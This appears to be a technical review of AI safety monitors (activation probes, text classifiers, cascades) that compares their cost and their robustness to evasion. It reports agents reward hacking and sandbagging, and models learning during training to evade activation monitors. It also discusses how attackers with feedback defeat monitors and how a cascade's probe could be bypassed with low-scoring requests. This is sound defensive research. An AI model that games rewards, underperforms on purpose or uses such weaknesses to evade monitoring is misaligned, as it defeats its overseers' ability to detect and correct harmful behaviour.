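Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) tested three open models on three agent benchmarks and found reward hacking in 50% to 96% of attempts. Its broad definition of reward hacking includes copying solutions from memory when the instructions call for original work, and reasoning about hidden tests.

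Goodfire's researchers used simple synthetic examples of code to find a difference-of-means direction in the activations. To check what the direction represented, they searched internet text for passages that activated it strongly. One was about computer makers who design machines to do well on speed tests, and another about a machine-learning system that cheated by hiding information in an image. Neither resembles a coding exercise, which suggests the direction tracks a broader idea of gaming a measure.

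The researchers report that probes caught cases that language models missed when reading the agents' written reasoning. This supports using both kinds of monitor, but it doesn't establish that the probes detect more overall, because the language models may catch cases that the probes miss. A fair comparison would measure the recall of both at the same false-positive rate.

False alarms are also less of a problem in this setting because reward hacking is so common. If half of all attempts involve it, 90% of the alarms from a monitor with 90% recall and a 10% false-positive rate are correct.

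OpenAI combines the two kinds of monitor to watch its own agents. Its *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a system that starts with activation probes, followed by a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent, an automated investigation and finally a human response. As in the cascades, the monitor that needs the least compute runs first.

In November 2026, Makelov and colleagues at OpenAI described how the company trains its activation classifiers. According to Alfano and colleagues, these classifiers pass each token's activations through a small neural network, combine the tokens with attention and a decay, and learn from one label per turn. Alfano and colleagues trained a probe with a similar attention design on their own data. Its partial AUROC was 0.786 on chunks, barely above Kimi K3's 0.781, and 0.930 on whole conversations, compared with 0.910 for Kimi K3.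 This suggests that the recurrent memory accounts for much of Iris's success at locating harm, although the probe was not a copy of OpenAI's system.

### What each approach costs

The table brings together the four main costs. The figures come from different systems, so they show rough scale better than exact rank.

| Approach | Extra computation | Delay | Labels | Work at each model release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
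| Prompted text monitor | Up to the cost of the monitored model again, if the monitor is as capable | A separate call for each message or step it checks | None for training, some for the threshold | Check the threshold |
| Trained text classifier | 23.7% in Anthropic's 2025 system | Can score a reply as the model writes it | Many, though a language model can write the examples | Check the threshold, perhaps retrain |
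| Activation probe | Under 1/10,000 of a prompted Gemini monitor | Small, but depends on the serving system | 3,175 examples for Gemini, over a million chunks for Iris | Retrain and reset the threshold |
| Probe followed by a text monitor | About 1/50 of Gemini 2.5 Flash alone | Longer only for uncertain cases | Those for the probe, plus some to set two thresholds | Retrain the probe and reset both thresholds |
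| Self-assessment | Reportedly under 2% | None for the user, since it runs after the reply | Assessments by a stronger model | Train the new model to assess itself |

A probe can noticeably slow a service even though it does very little computation. Iris has about 1/66,000 as many parameters as Beam uses for each token. When Alfano and colleagues ran it on the same processors as Beam, with 64 simultaneous users, output fell by 4.8% and the median wait for the first token rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds. The system held back each token until the probe had scored it. Moving the probe to a fifth processor reduced the loss of output to 0.6%, but output per processor was about 20% lower than without a monitor because the service now used five processors instead of four.

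Speed also depends on when the evidence of harm appears. In the 2,828 harmful test conversations, Iris raised its first alarm before the first harmful chunk in 279 cases, within it in 1,586 and after it in 795, and raised no alarm in the remaining 168. The first alarm would often have come in time for an operator to stop an agent before it acted, but in more than a quarter of the conversations it came late.

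Labels are probably the largest initial expense for a probe like Iris. With 10,000 labelled chunks, its recurrent design was no better than a simple network that scored each token separately. It outperformed that network with more data, and was still improving at about a million chunks. The data also have to resemble real use. At the 5% setting, Iris detected 97.8% of harmful conversations in the synthetic data and 92.5% in data from deployment, where it also raised more false alarms.

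Alfano and colleagues could reuse the labels for Beam's successor, but they would have to choose a layer and training settings again. They tried 648 combinations across six designs for the published comparison.

Refitting a probe would require the new model to process all the training conversations, which contain about 2.1 billion tokens. A text monitor would process the same number by reading about 52,000 similar conversations once. A service with millions of conversations between releases would soon recover the cost of refitting, while a company with a few thousand could reasonably pay for a text monitor instead.

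## How monitors hold up against inputs designed to evade them

A monitor's recall is the share of harmful inputs it catches in a test set that engineers collected. Attackers choose their own inputs and can keep trying until one gets through. A robustness figure is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what the attacker knew about the monitor.

### Three kinds of test

In a fixed-attack test, researchers run the monitor on attacks recorded earlier or written without reference to it. In a feedback test, the attacker sees the monitor's scores or decisions and uses them to make or select attacks. In a training test, researchers reward the monitored model during training for avoiding detection.

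*Adaptively Robust LLM Monitoring via Activation Watermarking* (2026) calls an attack adaptive, rather than fixed, if its maker queried a monitor of the same family as the operator's and used the answer. This definition includes attackers who practise on a home-made version of a published monitor without any access to the operator's own, but excludes those who only react to the model's refusals, however persistent they are.

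### Adversarial images

Most tests of image monitors on adversarial images use fixed attacks. Lee and colleagues built their Mahalanobis monitor to detect both adversarial and unfamiliar images, and it did well on both. But the attacks they used were designed to fool the classifier, not to evade the monitor.

A monitor that reads only the input has little evidence of an attack, because an adversarial image is almost identical to an ordinary photograph. A monitor that checks the network's confidence misses attacks that also make the network confident. The network's activations may still look abnormal during such an attack, but an attacker with feedback can take them into account too.

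The networks in the study by Guérin and colleagues still classified many of the adversarial images correctly, so a monitor that detects an attack has not necessarily detected an error.

### What interval bounds guarantee

Tests can only show how a monitor did against the attacks that someone tried. Interval bounds can prove something about every small change to an input. Suppose a neuron computes y = 2a − b, and a and b are each within 0.1 of 1. The lowest possible value is 2 × 0.9 − 1.1 = 0.7 and the highest is 2 × 1.1 − 0.9 = 1.3. In general, if each input x_i is within Δ of c_i, then

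Σ w_i c_i − Δ Σ |w_i| ≤ Σ w_i x_i ≤ Σ w_i c_i + Δ Σ |w_i|

If the neuron uses ReLU, any negative end of the range becomes zero. The next layer takes these ranges as its input, so a computer can repeat the calculation through the whole network.

*Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns* (Cheng, 2020) used these bounds to improve the box monitor and the on-off pattern monitor. For each training image, the engineer computes the range of values each monitored neuron could take if the image changed slightly, and widens the box to include that range. In the example, a training image with a = b = 1 adds the range from 0.7 to 1.3 to the box instead of the single value 1. A new image with a = 1.05 and b = 0.95 gives y = 1.15, which the wider box accepts. For on-off patterns, if a neuron's range includes the point where it switches on, the monitor accepts that neuron in either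 state.

The change can be to the pixels or to the activations of an earlier layer. If G_j is the j-th value at the chosen layer, the guarantee is:

if |G_j(x) − G_j(x_train)| ≤ Δ for every j and some training image, the monitor raises no alarm

This guarantees fewer false alarms near the training data, but not fewer misses. The wider box never raises an alarm where the original wouldn't, and if someone alters a training photograph by less than Δ to make the network fail, the monitor will always accept it.

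That was a reasonable goal for Cheng, whose monitor raised too many alarms on a laboratory race track when the lighting changed a little. The robust version cut false alarms from 0.62% to 0.125% and detected darkness, a construction site and ice on the track about as often as before. None of these conditions was an attempt at evasion. Some other monitors in the experiment had no false alarms, but they hardly ever raised a warning.

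Certified out-of-distribution (OOD) detection needs a lower bound on the monitor's suspicion score. Let y be that score, with an alarm threshold of 0.6, and let an unfamiliar image have a = b = 1. If an attacker can change each value by at most 0.1, the score stays at or above 0.7, so the monitor is certain to flag every altered version. If the attacker can change each value by 0.2, the lower bound falls to 0.4, which is below the threshold, so detection is no longer guaranteed.

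A certificate of this kind covers only one image and one size of change. A different unfamiliar image may have a low score even without any change. The bounds also get looser in deep networks, because interval arithmetic doesn't track when two quantities depend on the same input. If a lies between 0.9 and 1.1, interval arithmetic puts a − a between −0.2 and 0.2, although the answer is always 0. Other methods, such as zonotopes, track some of these dependencies but take more computation.

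Such certificates seem hard to apply to harmful requests. An attacker can paraphrase a request using hardly any of the same words, and a limit on how far each input value may move doesn't describe that kind of change.

### Jailbreaks and red teaming on Gemini

Kramár and colleagues tested their cyberattack monitors by applying a list of publicly known jailbreaks to harmful requests, which is a fixed-attack test. They also had Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrite each harmful request once, and kept only the rewrites that still led to a harmful reply. The table shows the share of attacks each monitor missed and its false alarms on short, harmless cybersecurity questions.

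| Monitor | Known jailbreaks missed | Automated red teaming missed | Harmless questions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 8.74% | 20.65% | 14.09% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, prompted | 10.64% | 33.87% | 6.71% |
| Rolling-window probe, scored by highest token | 3.58% | 22.97% | 12.75% |
| Rolling-window probe (the selected design) | 2.41% | 42.46% | 6.71% |
| Linear probe on average activations | 70.48% | 47.56% | 11.41% |

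The selected probe missed far fewer known jailbreaks than Flash but about twice as many red-team prompts. Jailbreaks made requests easier for the probe to detect, since it missed 8.6% of short attacks without a jailbreak and a smaller share with one. Flash missed almost the same share either way. The probe may be responding partly to the odd form of a jailbreak, in which case it might also flag a harmless question in the same form.

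Much of the gap on red-team prompts comes from how readily each monitor raises an alarm. Flash flagged twice as many harmless questions as the selected probe. Pro flagged the same share as the selected probe, and the gap between those two is smaller, at 34% for Pro and 42% for the probe. The probe scored by its highest token came within about two points of Flash on red-team prompts, with slightly fewer false alarms on the harmless questions. Text monitors still look somewhat better than probes against rewritten requests, but by less than the gap between Flash (20.65%) and the selected probe (42.46%) suggests.

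Kramár and colleagues call this red teaming adaptive, but the attacker got no feedback on individual prompts. An earlier version gave the attacker up to ten turns and told it after each one whether the attempt had passed the monitor and produced a harmful reply. In tests on 100 requests, this did no better than ten separate first attempts. The researchers used success rates to tune the attacker's general instructions, which raised its success rate from 20% to 26%, so the test falls between a fixed attack and one with feedback on each prompt. A more skilled attacker might make better use of feedback. The researchers state that their methods do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks.

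A high miss rate per attempt is less serious if the operator adds up the alarms for each account, as Anthropic does with self-assessment. An attacker who makes ten independent attempts against the selected probe would set off about six alarms on average. Kramár and colleagues advise against random decisions in a cascade, because an attacker could then benefit from repeating the same request.

### Replaying attacks on an agent

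Alfano and colleagues tested the Iris probe on attacks by Shade, an automated red-teaming agent from the security company Gray Swan. Shade had made 15,507 attempts to get the Beam model to carry out 88 harmful behaviours, and 1,282 attempts (8.27%) had succeeded. The researchers replayed the successful attempts with Iris at its 5% setting. Iris flagged 1,171 before the answer began and 24 more during it. It missed the other 87, or 0.56% of all attempts.

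Iris caught 93% of the successful attacks, close to its recall on ordinary harmful conversations. But Shade had adapted its attacks to Beam without any feedback from Iris, so this tested the probe only against fixed attacks. The result shows that an attack that defeats the model's own refusals doesn't automatically defeat a probe on the same model. The test didn't measure how many attacks would get through if Shade could react to the alarms.

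The count by behaviour is less reassuring. Before monitoring, Shade succeeded at least once on 77 of the 88 behaviours (88%). With Iris, 16 behaviours (18%) still had at least one unflagged success. Someone who needs only one working attack would care more about this change than about the average over attempts.

### When the attacker gets feedback

Monitors of both kinds lose performance once an attacker can respond to them. *Stress-Testing Sandbagging Detection Under Adaptive Attack* (2026) examined detectors of sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on a test. An external text audit separated sandbagging from honest answers with an AUROC of 0.978. After the attacker revised the attack in response, the AUROC fell to 0.560 while the attack still worked. The audit was simple, and a strong language model might have held up better.

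Probes have the same problem. *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* (2026) tested probes that read the start of a model's response. On a Llama model, the probe caught every attack of two types, but only 65% of attacks chosen for their low probe scores, and 30% of these attacks still succeeded. On a Mistral model, a probe trained for one type of attack caught none of the adaptive versions. In *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026), a fixed attack reversed a monitor's verdict on 70.8% of cases that broke the rules. Another method, which scored the content, resisted that attack but failed against one optimised on its score.

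Alpman and Altun gave their attacker 20 queries, which is very few for a determined one. The AUROC of a probe rotated from another model fell from 0.99 to 0.95, and at a false-positive rate of 1% the probe caught only 50% of attacks. On ordinary prompt injections, a rotated probe with an AUROC of 0.99 caught 85% at the same false-positive rate. A probe trained on the new model itself caught 83% under attack, so rotating the probe seems to have reduced its robustness much more than its accuracy.

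These figures come from different models, attacks and tasks, so we can't tell from them whether text monitors or probes are harder to evade. They do show that a monitor's good result against fixed attacks is weak evidence that it will hold up against an attacker who gets feedback.

Evasion tests need controls. One Llama probe in *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* stopped every attack of another type, but it also stopped every harmless prompt used for comparison. The sandbagging study included eight models whose hidden triggers worked under the prompt used to check them but not under the detectors' prompt, so the detectors' scores on those models don't show how well they catch an active attack. In the same study, a probe trained against the base model was detecting fine-tuning, and it flagged 99% of examples from harmlessly fine-tuned versions.

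### Secrecy against independence

Supporters of model-specific monitors can argue that these monitors are harder to evade because they are secret and differ from model to model. A customer who rents a closed model can't see its activations or the probe's weights, and a new probe with each release may make old attacks useless. But anyone can download and study a published text monitor such as Llama Guard, and an attack that defeats it may work on every product that uses it.

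But an operator can keep a text monitor private too. Secrecy also doesn't help much if an immediate block gives the attacker feedback, which is why Anthropic runs self-assessment in the background. An operator could also run a probe or a text monitor in the background.

Monitors built for different models may also be less varied than they look. Rotated probes for properties of the input kept nearly all their performance on other models, so probes fitted to different models evidently respond to much the same things in a request. An attack that works against one probe might therefore work against another, though no experiment described here measured this directly.

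*Adaptively Robust LLM Monitoring via Activation Watermarking* describes a monitor built around a secret key, which is meant to make secrecy more dependable. As in encryption, the attacker is assumed to know the method but not the key. If the key leaks, an operator could in principle replace it and keep the same method. The paper doesn't cover attackers who can query the operator's own monitor, so the protection applies mainly when attackers can't see the monitor's alarms.

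The argument for external monitors is that further training can alter the activations that a probe reads. *LLMs Learn to Evade Latent Monitors from Prior Feedback Alone* (2026) reports that a model can learn during training to evade activation monitors, and that refitting the monitors on the model's ordinary activations does little to restore detection. None of the Gemini, Iris or transfer experiments tested monitors against this kind of training. Alfano and colleagues leave open whether Iris would withstand it, particularly if developers use the probe's scores to train the model.

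An external monitor doesn't depend on the model's weights, which removes one way for it to fail. But it still depends on the text the model writes, and training can change that too. Alfano and colleagues cite earlier work in which monitoring a model's written reasoning became less reliable when training optimised against the monitor.

Keeping a monitor secret therefore matters most when users are trying to evade it. If the model's training might reward evasion, independence matters most, and the safest course is to keep at least one monitor entirely out of training, whether it was built for one model or is usable on any.

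### Varied data, several layers and pairs of monitors

More varied training data helps a probe with unfamiliar traffic. Alfano and colleagues trained one version of Iris only on synthetic conversations and another on a similar number of examples that also included data from real use and from vendors. On test conversations from those added sources, the partial AUROC rose from 0.698 to 0.836. On synthetic conversations, it fell only from 0.937 to 0.930.

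The benefit against deliberate attacks is less clear. A probe trained only on direct requests had a partial AUROC of 0.910 on adversarial ones, compared with 0.917 for a probe trained on adversarial requests. Either the direct requests provided most of the training the probe needed, or the adversarial requests differed little from them in the features the probe uses. The attacker wasn't trying to evade the probe in either case.

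Reading several layers gives an attacker more to evade. In Alpman and Altun's test, combining rotated probes from four layers cut the loss of AUROC by 35% and raised recall at a 1% false-positive rate from 50% to 64%. This closed less than half the gap to the native probe's 83%, but added almost no computation. Choosing a single good layer is harder. In *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot*, selecting the layer by how well it generalised helped on Mistral, but on Llama it produced a probe that flagged every harmless prompt from a new source.

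Pairing a probe with a text monitor should help most if they miss different attacks. In the Gemini results, the selected probe missed 42.46% of red-team prompts and Flash missed 20.65%. A system that raises an alarm when either monitor does would miss only the prompts that both miss. As a rough estimate, that would be 0.4246 × 0.2065, or about 8.8%, if their errors were independent. If every prompt that Flash missed also got past the probe, the system would miss 20.65%, no better than Flash alone. With a correlation of 0.28, which Gorbett and colleagues measured between models' errors on false claims, it would miss about 14%.

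The evidence supports only a position between those extremes. Cascades on Gemini and the combined classifiers at Anthropic did better than their parts, so the monitors' errors can't overlap completely. But Kramár and colleagues don't report how often the probe and Flash missed the same attack, and none of the results here shows that the errors of a probe and a text monitor are independent. Even if the errors were independent on fixed attacks, they might not be against an attacker with feedback from the pair, who would look for inputs that both monitors miss.

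Flagging a prompt when either monitor raises an alarm also produces more false alarms. On the harmless cybersecurity questions, the probe's false alarm rate is 6.71% and Flash's is 14.09%, so the combined rate would be between 14.09% and 20.8%, depending on how many false alarms they share. The system would also lose most of the savings of a cascade, because Flash would have to read every prompt.

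In a cascade, an attacker with feedback would try to write requests that the probe scores too low to pass to the text monitor. An operator can reduce this risk by also sending the text monitor a small random sample of low-scoring requests. The sample can reveal that attacks are getting past the probe, though it won't stop a particular attack. It would also provide the missing data on how often both monitors fail together.
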